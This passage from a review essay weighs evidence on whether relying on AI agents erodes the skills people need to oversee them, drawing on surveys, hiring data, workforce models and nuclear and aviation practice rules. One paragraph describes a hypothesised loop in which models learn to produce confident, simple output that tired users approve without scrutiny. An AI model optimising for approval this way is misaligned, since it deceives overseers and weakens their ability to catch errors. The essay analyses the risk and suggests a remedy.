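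There is a good case that supervising an agent is hard. The developer has to follow the agent's goal, its plan and what it has done so far while trying to finish her own work. She is both the user who wants the task done and the overseer who might have to stop the agent. The interviews support this, and so do the experiments in which people accepted wrong advice.

Mitchell and colleagues infer that supervision makes people worse at supervising. They base this on studies of other kinds of AI use, such as the one of cancer specialists with "intuition rust". They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but a difference in brain activity during a task doesn't show that someone has lost a skill. None of this work tested how well people who supervise agents find errors, then retested them a year later.

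The slogan also combines two activities that could have opposite effects. Handing over the coding takes away practice at coding, but a developer who closely reads ten changes a day may be getting more practice at review than she ever had. The argument depends on whether people can stay good at reviewing work they no longer do. Bainbridge thought they couldn't. Shen and Tamkin's results on debugging give her some support, but their programmers were learning something new.

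Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in training. If a developer of agents treats users' approvals as a sign of success, tired users who approve everything might teach the next model to produce confident summaries and simple plans that people approve without much scrutiny. This is plausible, because they cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, but they don't show that it has happened with agents. A company could weaken the loop by checking a sample of approved work before using the approvals in training.

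They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The developers who had begun to restrict agents in advance and plan with them were already adapting.

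Their proposals include having people regularly do the task without AI and giving the oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work. Like Gan and Gan, they also suggest planting known errors, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse in performance reviews.

### An inventory of risks that a language model wrote

La Malfa and colleagues appear to offer numbers on the same question. In their inventory of workplace-agent risks, 1,782 scenarios concern what they call capability erosion, and 97% of these come from augmentation. Most describe workers who stop questioning or checking the agent's output, rather than lose a manual skill.

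The scenarios, however, are hypothetical. La Malfa and colleagues took 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to generate up to five risks for each. The model also labelled each scenario as automation or augmentation and rated its severity. Its instructions were to consider how people interact with agents, and the framework behind them already listed over-reliance as a danger, which partly explains why the model mentioned over-reliance so often.

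La Malfa and colleagues asked 45 workers to each rate the plausibility of ten scenarios from their own occupation, and the average rating was 4 out of 5. Because workers in the same job rated the same ten, these 450 ratings cover only 100 of the 8,356 scenarios. A second language model rated all 8,356, and its ratings were even more favourable. But a plausible risk can still be rare, and neither the workers nor the model estimated how often any of these things happen.

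The 97% is even weaker evidence, because it follows largely from how La Malfa and colleagues define automation. A manager could use the inventory as a list of things to watch for, but not as grounds for concluding that full automation would be safer for her staff's skills than working with an agent.

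## What workers and executives say in surveys

In surveys about deskilling, most managers and clinicians say it worries them, and many managers say they already see it. Yet in a much larger survey of Claude users, most said AI helps them learn more. Both groups could be right, because people can learn new things while losing old skills. But none of these surveys tested anyone's skill, so they are better evidence of people's fears, plans and behaviour than of their abilities.

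### Executives and training managers

*When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group poll of 70 senior executives in several industries. Half said they were already seeing deskilling in their organisations, and more than 60% expected it to become a material threat within three to five years. Only about one company in ten had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives to address deskilling, and a third had never explicitly discussed it.

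In a sample of 70 companies, "one in ten" is seven. Even if the executives were a random sample, the true figure could be from about 38% to 62% where the survey reports "half".

It is also unclear what the executives meant by deskilling, because two problems they mentioned can occur without anyone losing a skill. Almost 90% mentioned staff who rely on AI output without challenging it, which is deference, and 53% mentioned junior staff developing more slowly, which is closer to never-skilling.

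*AI training may be weakening workers' human skills* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a General Assembly poll of 510 human-resources and training leaders at large companies in six countries, 52% of whom said that AI was degrading skills such as communication, conflict resolution and collaboration. The Boston Consulting Group executives thought judgement and decision-making were most at risk, and considered empathy and active listening relatively safe. Perhaps each group notices the skills it deals with most. The executives' worry matters more for overseeing AI, because a reviewer can find a bug without being good at resolving conflicts.

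Training leaders may also lack good information about skill. In the same poll, 36% counted course completions among their main measures of success, and 26% said distinguishing completions from real competence was a major challenge.

The wording of a question can also inflate the result. osna.fm's *Will AI Skills Erosion Force Businesses to Retrain Workforces?* describes a poll by Horváth, another consultancy, of executives at 200 companies in Germany, the United States and the Nordic countries. In the poll, 74% agreed that AI tools make employees unlearn independent thinking and start trusting answers without assessing them. An executive who had seen only the second effect would probably still agree with the whole statement.

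### Nurses and doctors

The research firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States in March 2026 for Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). Deskilling concerned 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The survey asked only "How concerned are you about deskilling?", so clinicians' answers don't show that they fear losing their own skills, as news reports inferred. Some may have been thinking of careless colleagues. The 254 patients in the survey had no clinical skills to lose, and 68% of them were concerned too.

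The answers may also reflect a general wariness of AI. Across both professions, 74% were concerned about deskilling, 74% about AI making things up and 72% about sponsored content biasing its answers. Many respondents had little experience with AI, since 43% of doctors and 34% of nurses in the previous year's survey had never used it at work. Their concern is probably more a prediction than an observation. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but 'deskilling' is a top concern* (2026) describes similar worries in an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 clinicians.

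Despite their concern, 73% of the doctors and nurses in Wolters Kluwer's survey were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without consulting another source, so at least 47% were both concerned about deskilling and confident in their judgement. Some of that confidence is probably misplaced, since wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

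### Trust in the AI and trust in oneself

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week for three real examples each. People can describe particular pieces of work more accurately than a general trend. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically about the task and rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI, in their own ability to do the task without it, and in their ability to evaluate its output.

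People said they had thought critically in 59% of the 936 usable examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI roughly halved the odds that they reported critical thinking, which would lower a 60% chance, for example, to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability raised the odds by about 30%, and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output raised them by about 36%.

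These are correlations, and checking an AI's work could itself lower people's trust in it, because they find its mistakes. Less checking also doesn't always mean worse oversight, since correcting grammar calls for less checking than drafting a contract. Lee and colleagues didn't assess the AI's output, so they couldn't tell whether people's trust was justified.

They also asked how much effort six kinds of thinking took with AI compared with working without it.

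| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

AI saved the least effort on checking, and sometimes checking took more effort with AI. "Less effort" could mean that a person did the same thinking with help, left the thinking to the AI, or skipped it. The last two harm skill, and the first may too if the effort kept the person in practice.

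People's reasons for not thinking critically are more useful to an employer than these ratings. Forty-four of the 319 mentioned a lack of time, including a salesperson who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. A manager who wants more checking could start by changing such quotas. Fifty-eight said they had trouble inspecting the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know enough about the subject. Only 13 said they had thought critically to build their skills.

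### Claude users who say they learn more

The most positive answers come from the Anthropic Economic Index Survey, which Anthropic (2026) launched in April 2026. Of about 9,700 Claude users, 68% said that they learn more with AI and 57% said that it had made their skills more valuable. Anthropic linked each person's answers to a sample of their Claude sessions. Respondents who handed over whole tasks more often were about as likely as the others to say they were learning more, and more likely to say their skills had become more valuable.

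If delegating prevents learning, the heaviest delegators should have reported learning less, but they may not have been able to tell. The information scientist Kevin Crowston told Lenharo that people can perform at a high level by borrowing skills from the AI without developing them. Working this way might feel a lot like learning. The Turkish students with the open chatbot similarly didn't realise that they had done worse.

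A skill can also become more valuable while it declines. A programmer may earn more because she now directs several agents, even though she has become worse at debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this and says its data do not rule out skill erosion.

The sample leans towards people whom AI suits. About 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also left out anyone with fewer than five recent sessions, so the survey would have missed people who stopped using Claude because they decided it was making them worse at their jobs.

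### Why the answers clash

Much of the disagreement may arise because the executives and training leaders were describing their staff, while the Claude users were describing themselves. People may see themselves as exceptions. The respondents to Anthropic's survey were also more worried about other people losing their jobs than about losing their own. Managers might notice a decline that their staff miss, but they might also remember a terrible AI-written report more readily than the good ones.

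People can also gain and lose skills at the same time. A marketing manager who builds her first database with Claude has learned something, even if her writing is getting worse because Claude now drafts her copy. If she reported learning more in a survey and her boss reported deskilling, both could be correct.

Interviews with 81,000 Claude users suggest that the same people often value AI for learning and worry that it will weaken their thinking. An AI interviewer spoke to them in December 2025, across 159 countries and in 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. SmarterX reports that 33% mentioned learning benefits and 17% worried about cognitive decline. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that people who valued AI for learning were three times as likely to have this worry. If the comparison is with everyone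 else, these figures imply that about 31% of those who valued AI for learning mentioned the worry, against about 10% of the rest. The difference may partly reflect talkative people raising more subjects of every kind. Anthropic's own engineers similarly reported learning faster but feared losing deeper competence.

The findings also suit the sponsors' commercial interests. Boston Consulting Group sells advice to executives, and Goel and colleagues follow their alarming figures with six strategies for dealing with the problem. General Assembly sells training, and *The State of AI Adoption* (General Assembly, 2025) offers employers help acquiring skills. Anthropic sells Claude, and Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, a medical reference that clinicians use to check AI answers. Wolters Kluwer (2026) has promoted UpToDate alongside a warning about deskilling.

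This is a reason to read the exact questions before repeating the headlines, though it doesn't make the figures false. Findings that are awkward for the sponsor deserve somewhat more weight. For example, six of the seven researchers on the Lee survey worked for Microsoft, and they still reported that people who trusted AI more thought less critically.

### How badly people misjudge the time AI saves

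People make large errors even about effects of AI that are much easier to observe than skill, such as the time a task takes. Yu and colleagues asked one group to predict how long simple tasks would take, then had other people do them. The group predicted 99 seconds for people working alone, close to the actual 94. They predicted 43 seconds for people using AI, but the work took 86. On the easiest tasks, AI made people about ten seconds slower, partly because they had to write or paste in a request.

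People also underestimated how much they would use AI. They said they would choose it for 20% of the easy tasks, but other participants who were given the choice used it for 38%. Experience didn't correct the mistake about time, since people who had just used AI were more inclined to think it was faster. They may have mistaken ease for speed. In related work by Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, AI made tasks feel easier even though it didn't make them faster overall.

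All of these tasks took under five minutes, so the results may not apply to a week of programming. But programmers have made the same kind of mistake. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. According to METR (2026), they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points, so they thought it had made them faster.

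That slowdown is out of date. In later data, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original experiment took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but the true benefit is probably larger, because many developers who didn't want to work without AI avoided the experiment or kept some tasks out of it.

Developers are probably faster with AI now, but they may still exaggerate the gain. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains. It could see public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only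 about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the survey is weak evidence about the average programmer.

There is little reason to expect workers to judge a skill they no longer use without AI more accurately than they estimate time, since they can check a time estimate against a clock but have no similar check for the skill.

### What people can report reliably

Among 70 people surveyed, half said their companies were seeing deskilling, but only one in ten said their company had a strategy or initiatives to address it. The second finding is more trustworthy, because an executive should know whether her company has a plan. Clinicians can likewise say whether they know of a policy, and only 27% of those in Wolters Kluwer's survey were aware of a published one on AI use where they worked.

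In a separate Boston Consulting Group survey of more than 11,000 workers, 47% said they spent more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself, according to Consultancy.com.au's *AI is reshaping jobs faster than companies are reshaping work* (2026). Channel Dive reports that more than two-thirds of AI users were more satisfied with their jobs, but 41% found overseeing AI a burden. If the 47% is roughly right, many people are already getting less of the practice that Bainbridge thought overseers needed.

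David Martin, who helped to write up the executive poll, recommends a week without AI every quarter, according to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026). Employers could also use that week to test skills by comparing the quality of the work from one quarter to the next. It would probably have to be compulsory, because a voluntary test could miss the people who rely on AI most. In METR's later experiment, 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

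## Hiring data and the supply of future experts

Even if a company keeps its current reviewers skilled, it will need new ones when they retire, and most of those will come from the juniors that it or its competitors hire now. In the United States, employment of young workers has fallen well behind in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them. It is unclear how much of this is due to AI, and the evidence from other countries is mixed. Any resulting shortage of experts would take years to appear.

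### Why junior jobs matter for oversight

AI tends to take over routine tasks that are easy to check, such as a first draft, a simple bug fix or a search through documents. Firms used to give these tasks to juniors, partly because a senior could correct the result quickly, and the corrections taught the junior what a good answer looked like. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes two hypothetical junior analysts who hand in indistinguishable memos, one written with a lot of AI help and the other with none. The unaided analyst's extra hours would let her spot a bad argument in a senior colleague's draft ten years later, though they look like a waste at the time.

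A firm can later run short of experts who can check AI's work if it hires too few juniors, or if it hires enough but gives AI the tasks they would have learned from. Hiring data can measure a fall in junior jobs, but not whether the people hired are learning.

### The American payroll study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covered 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to language models. They also measured exposure by counting real conversations with Claude about those tasks. Neither measure shows whether a particular employer uses AI.

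Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10%. This left 19% fewer young workers in the exposed jobs than if those jobs had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew.

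The gap between the most and least exposed occupations comes from hiring rather than from firms pushing young people out faster. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and their rate of leaving fell at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. Young workers who already have jobs are still gaining experience, but fewer are joining them.

The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about ten percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure, and the difference shrank steadily with age. Using Claude to augment work had no clear link with employment among young people and a small positive link among workers over 40. These labels describe how people talk to Claude, not how employers divide up work. A senior developer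 who works closely with Claude may no longer need a junior, yet her conversations would count as augmentation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how much they rely on codified knowledge, which can be taught from textbooks, and tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. This would make sense if AI has learned what is in textbooks but not what people pick up on the job. However, the measure of codified knowledge relied heavily on how much formal education a job requires, and its link with young people's employment was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. The link between tacit knowledge and experienced workers' employment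 held after that adjustment.

### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, which differ from other jobs in many ways that could affect hiring. For a sample of firms followed since 2018, the table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when the researchers allow for some of these differences.

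| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of graduates | 9 (weak evidence) |
| All three | 8 (could be chance) |

Adjusting for graduates halves the gap, but the result is hard to interpret. If the pandemic disrupted recent graduates' education and made them less attractive to employers, the smaller figure is the better estimate. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that graduates bring, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

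Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic and then fell back relative to the others. By November 2022 they had returned to roughly their 2018 and 2019 position, so the end of the boom does not fully explain the later decline.

ADP's clients may not represent the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data but about two in a large government survey, where it could be due to chance. The two sources were much closer in professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23 and 21 points. The study is therefore more reliable on law firms and software companies than on the whole economy.

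Hosseini and Lichtinger made a more direct comparison, between firms that use AI and firms that don't, using data on 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. Brookings reports that firms adopting generative AI sharply reduced junior hiring relative to the others, while their senior employment barely changed. But some firms may have adopted AI because they already planned to hire fewer juniors.

### Evidence from other countries

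*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms. If young people who find a job now stay in it longer, the number gaining experience may have fallen by less than the number of hires. However, a firm could shift from junior to senior staff without changing its total headcount.

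Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a broader cause. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* likewise finds little evidence of a large effect, though some people seem to find it harder to get work in the most exposed occupations.

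In 2025, 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe, so any effect on young workers should have appeared there early. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) describes a study that used three methods and found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable. In Sweden, researchers found that young people were struggling to get jobs in AI-related fields while older workers' employment rose. However, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) links the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy.

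Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to a cooling economy and considers the evidence too thin to blame AI or remote work specifically. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, concluded that the role of language models "appears to be limited". Unemployment among 25- to 29-year-olds was 9.0% in early 2026, almost the same as three years earlier (ECB, 2026).

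But national totals can hide a sharp change in one occupation. Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), of the French statistics office, describe a downturn in programming employment in France and the United States that seems to affect mainly young entrants, even though the industry's output is growing. People also already supervise AI agents most in programming, so a shortage of people qualified to check AI's work might appear there first.

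### A model of juniors and seniors

Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model from one worker to a firm with juniors and seniors. Juniors do codified tasks, which AI covers well, while seniors do tacit tasks, where AI helps less and a skilled person has to judge its output. The firm has a fixed amount of work to do.

Demand for juniors falls first because AI speeds up their work more than seniors'. In the main version of the model, full adoption raises a junior's output by 49% and a senior's by 19%. The firm can then do the same codified work with 33% fewer juniors (1 − 1/1.49) and the same tacit work with 16% fewer seniors (1 − 1/1.19).

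Demand for juniors may later recover because AI companies' models gradually become able to handle tasks that used to be tacit. Juniors with AI then take over those tasks from seniors, who cost more than twice as much. Juniors make up 58% of the staff in 2022 and 66% in 2035. Their number also starts to rise after a low point, but in the main version it does not return to its 2022 level by 2052.

Some of these juniors have to replace seniors who retire. In the model, they become seniors only by practising without AI on tasks that AI does not cover, because practice on the other tasks builds abilities that the tool already supplies. The practice that counts depends on

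number of juniors × share of their work done without AI × share of tasks that AI does not cover

By 2035 this measure has fallen to 36% of its 2022 level, and the firm has been short of seniors since 2032. In the main version, nearly all of the loss comes from juniors handing work to AI, although Catrinescu stresses that the pool of uncovered tasks is shrinking. If juniors did everything unaided, the measure would still be at 98% of its 2022 level.

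The remedy in the model is to give juniors some of the uncovered work and have them do it without AI.

| | Seniors do all uncovered work | Juniors do a fifth of it, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Practice that forms seniors, 2035 (2022 = 100%) | 36% | 59% |
| Work lost through lack of skill, 2035 | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| Work lost through lack of skill, 2050 | 9.1% | 4.7% |

The firm loses more at first because beginners do hard work badly, but it loses less in the long run because it has enough senior staff. A manager judged on the next three years would probably reject this trade-off.

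These dates depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Junior numbers reach their low point in 2027 because Catrinescu assumed that adoption would follow a curve with its midpoint in mid-2025. In two alternative versions of the model, they keep falling. Catrinescu also assumed how fast AI learns tacit tasks and what share of tacit work is specific to one firm. The model implies that by mid-2026 firms needed 17 to 31% fewer seniors than in 2022, but the payroll data show no such decline. Catrinescu attributes this to firms keeping staff they don't strictly need and to increased demand for their output.

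The recovery in junior jobs looks especially doubtful, because it depends on the firm still needing people to operate the AI on codified work. If one senior can direct a dozen agents that do this work, she has little reason to hire juniors again. In the versions of the model meant to represent agents, junior numbers do not return to their 2022 level by 2052 either.

### Why one firm gains little by training

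The firm in Catrinescu's model has to train its own senior staff, but a real firm can hire them from a competitor. Suppose a law firm gives up £60,000 of output to train a junior, who is then worth £30,000 a year more to any firm in the city. She can ask for most of that £30,000 in extra pay, because another firm would offer it. The firm that trained her recovers little of the £60,000, while a rival that trained nobody can hire her for the same salary. Competition for trained workers has a similar effect in *Managing the Human Fallback*.

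Juniors used to cover much of the cost of their training by doing useful routine work for modest pay. Now that AI does that work cheaply, they have less to offer in return for training. They could accept lower salaries, but few people can afford to work for almost nothing for several years.

If every firm leaves training to others, firms will eventually have nobody to hire. Brookings calls this a coordination failure that no firm can solve alone, and assigns it to industry associations, credentialing bodies and public policy. For example, an industry could charge all its firms a levy and pay the ones that train, or a profession could require a period of unaided work before people qualify.

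The argument is weaker for knowledge that is useful at only one firm, such as why it treats a difficult client the way it does. Competitors won't pay for this knowledge, so the firm that teaches it keeps most of the benefit. Brookings points out that the firm can't buy it elsewhere either. A firm that neglects this training mainly harms itself, and a levy would be the wrong remedy for its short-sightedness.

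Higher pay for scarce experts should also encourage training, but it may come too late. At the learning speed Catrinescu assumes, a beginner needs about ten years of unaided practice to become a senior. Firms that wait for salaries to rise before training beginners could therefore be short of experts for a decade.

Training too many people is also a risk. AI is improving so fast that firms may need far fewer experts in ten years than they do now. Brookings expects experts to remain essential because it considers AI much less helpful with new problems, but that is already untrue in mathematics. Requiring firms to hire as many juniors as before could prepare people for jobs that no longer exist. For oversight, an industry needs enough experts to check the AI and take over from it, which may be fewer than it has now.

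### Other ways to become an expert

Learning faster with AI has the most evidence behind it. Brookings cites Benjamin Bloom's finding that one-to-one tutoring beats classroom teaching by about two standard deviations, and accepts that AI could in principle provide such tutoring to everyone. But it objects that people mostly ask chatbots for answers, and that a chatbot that refused to give them would lose its users. This objection applies less to employers, who can choose the tool their trainees use. When their AI assistant was down, customer-support agents kept some of what they had learned from it, and the three Polish doctors who trained with an AI detector did well without it. But these studies covered fairly narrow skills, and none followed beginners until they became experts who could judge unfamiliar problems.

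Juniors might also learn by checking AI's work under supervision. Catrinescu takes this possibility seriously, because knowing where AI fails may be what the job now requires, but leaves open whether checking can replace unaided practice. A junior who checks an agent's work learns only if she finds out what she missed. If a senior signs off the work and answers for the errors, the senior learns from them instead of the junior.

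She may also stop forming her own view. Catrinescu cites five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro with 3,132 participants. In one of them, people without AI withheld judgement 35% of the time, compared with 1% for people who automatically saw AI advice. The researchers designed the questions so that the advice was almost always wrong, and they tested people's answers, not what they learned. The result is therefore better evidence that unstructured checking is risky than that supervised checking fails.

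The case for simulation is less certain. A simulator lets a trainee face a rare failure without hurting anyone, but it cannot reproduce a fault that nobody foresaw, as Bainbridge noted. Airline pilots train on simulators but also fly real aircraft, so their experience doesn't show that simulation can replace ordinary work. Catrinescu suggests a cheaper method, studying past decisions as historians do. A trainee engineer could read an account of an outage up to the diagnosis, make her own, and then read what the fault was. Nobody has tested whether this produces experts. Published accounts also leave out failures that companies did not survive or wanted to hide, and they don't cover her own employer's systems.

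A firm could instead have juniors attempt real tasks before they see the AI's answer, then send the client the AI's version. The firm would pay only for the juniors' time. Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment gives this idea some support, since people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. The method would work less well on a firm's most unusual tasks, where the AI has no reliable answer for juniors to compare with their own. Paying for work that nobody uses is also hard to justify if the junior may soon leave for a competitor.

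## Rules that require practice or competent oversight

A firm that gains by letting skills fade may keep its people in practice only if a regulator requires it to. US regulators require reactor operators and airline pilots to have done a minimum amount of recent work, and also test them. The EU's AI Act instead requires companies to assign competent people to oversee high-risk AI. The nuclear rules come closest to ensuring that people can do the work unaided, because they require a yearly test as well as a minimum number of hours.

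### Shifts, landings and tests

Under *Operators' Licenses* in the US Code of Federal Regulations, a licensed reactor operator loses active status if she works too few shifts. In the same code, *Pilot qualification* sets a minimum number of recent take-offs and landings for airline pilots, and *Pilots* requires them to do certain exercises in a flight simulator.

| | Reactor operators | Airline pilots |
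|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days, in that type of aircraft or an approved simulator |
| After falling short | 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full plant tour and shift handovers | Three supervised take-offs and landings, including a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach to the lowest permitted limit |
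| Regular tests or exercises | Operating test every year | Hand-flown simulator exercises, most of them every 24 months |

The reactor shifts add up to 56 or 60 hours a quarter, or about a week and a half of full-time work. Watching colleagues doesn't count, because the operator has to fill a position that requires a licence and be responsible for its duties. But a quiet shift counts as much as one with an emergency, so she could stay active for years without handling a serious fault. Time on shift probably improves her awareness of the plant more than her skill at diagnosis. The same is true of the 40 supervised hours, since she learns from a tour and a few handovers what changed while she was away.

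The annual test covers much of what the shifts miss. It samples abilities such as reading instruments, responding to alarms and controlling the plant in an emergency. The standard training programme also has operators practise responding to particular faults, on a simulator if necessary. Every year they practise for a loss of coolant or electrical power, and every two years for a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can approve a different programme based on an analysis of the job, but operators still have to pass the annual test.

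A plant's owner normally tests its own operators. It has a reason to set easy tests, because an operator who fails may need more training before she can return to work. The Commission can run the tests instead, and the rules forbid anything that would compromise the tests.

The pilots' 90-day rule is a weaker guide to what happens when automation fails. Three landings show that a pilot has recently handled the aircraft near the ground, but the rule doesn't require her to land by hand. It also doesn't cover the thinking skills that seem to fade faster than manual control. A pilot who falls short of three landings gets a more relevant test, in which she must deal with a simulated engine failure and a check pilot must certify that she is proficient. A pilot who made her three landings on time doesn't have to take that test under this rule.

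Other rules partly make up for this. The simulator exercises include flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings and recovering from a stall. Captains also need a proficiency check every 12 months, according to LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*.

### Advice to fly by hand

Before the simulator exercises became compulsory, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried advising airlines. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) warned them that constant use of the autopilot could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when something went wrong. An analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low, but it set no target and didn't ask airlines to report what they did.

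That July, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed short of the runway in San Francisco after its crew misunderstood the automation and let the aircraft get too slow. In November the FAA published a rule that added the simulator exercises but gave airlines until 2019 to comply.

The DOT Office of Inspector General then looked at whether the advice had worked. Its report *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it couldn't know whether they were doing so more often. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure.

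The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81. Only two had analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged it made an exception for "low-threat" environments, but its managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. An inspector who read only the written policy could have concluded that the airline was following the FAA's recommendation.

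Tests did not reliably measure manual flying skill either. Pilots had to show that they could handle take-offs, landings and abnormal events, but the requirements let them use varying amounts of automation. One pilot who carried out evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of a mistake while being graded. This is one person's account, but doing so would be a sensible response to such a test, and a pass might then mainly show that the pilot was good with the autopilot.

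Asking pilots how much they practise would not have been a good substitute. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Yet the pilots' average scores on manoeuvres with only basic instruments ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the 4 that the FAA's standard required.

The DOT Office of Inspector General wanted the FAA to define measures of how well pilots monitor their aircraft, and to set standards for whether pilots get enough chance to practise manual flying. The FAA offered guidance on monitoring but rejected measures as the basis for training. On manual flying, it pointed to its new training rule. The auditors left both recommendations open, partly because the FAA had not explained how it knew that the new exercises would be enough.

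### What the FAA recommends now

The FAA's current guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), goes further than the 2013 alert by recommending that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially entire flights. But the FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. It prefers to let captains decide based on weather, traffic and crew fatigue.

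There is a good argument against setting a quota for manual flying, since a pilot who was short of hours at the end of the month might fly by hand in conditions that called for the autopilot. But an airline could still record manual flying without setting a quota. The FAA suggests using flight data and test results to check whether a policy works, but this guidance is not binding, so an airline can skip these checks without breaking a rule.

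The guidance is more useful on how to test people. Pilots know many of the required exercises so well that their results may not reflect their skill at anything else. The FAA therefore recommends adding unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance from instruments or air traffic control.

The FAA also wants exercises to continue until the aircraft has landed. For example, the trim, which helps hold the nose at the right angle, might start to move on its own. An examiner who ends the exercise once the pilot has steadied the aircraft won't learn whether she could have diagnosed the fault, found a suitable airport and landed there. A test for people who oversee AI would have the same flaw if it ended when a reviewer flagged a suspicious line of code, before she had worked out what was wrong with it.

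European regulators are warier of practice with passengers on board. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), calls for a careful assessment of when pilots should practise on commercial flights. It also recommends that airlines use flight data to check whether manual flying makes their flights less precise. This advice is voluntary too, and European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height.

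The disagreement matters outside aviation because practice on real work can harm the people it serves. A hospital that has radiologists read some scans without AI may miss cancers that the AI would have found. It could reduce this risk by running the AI afterwards as a check, or by having radiologists practise on old scans with known results.

### What the EU AI Act requires

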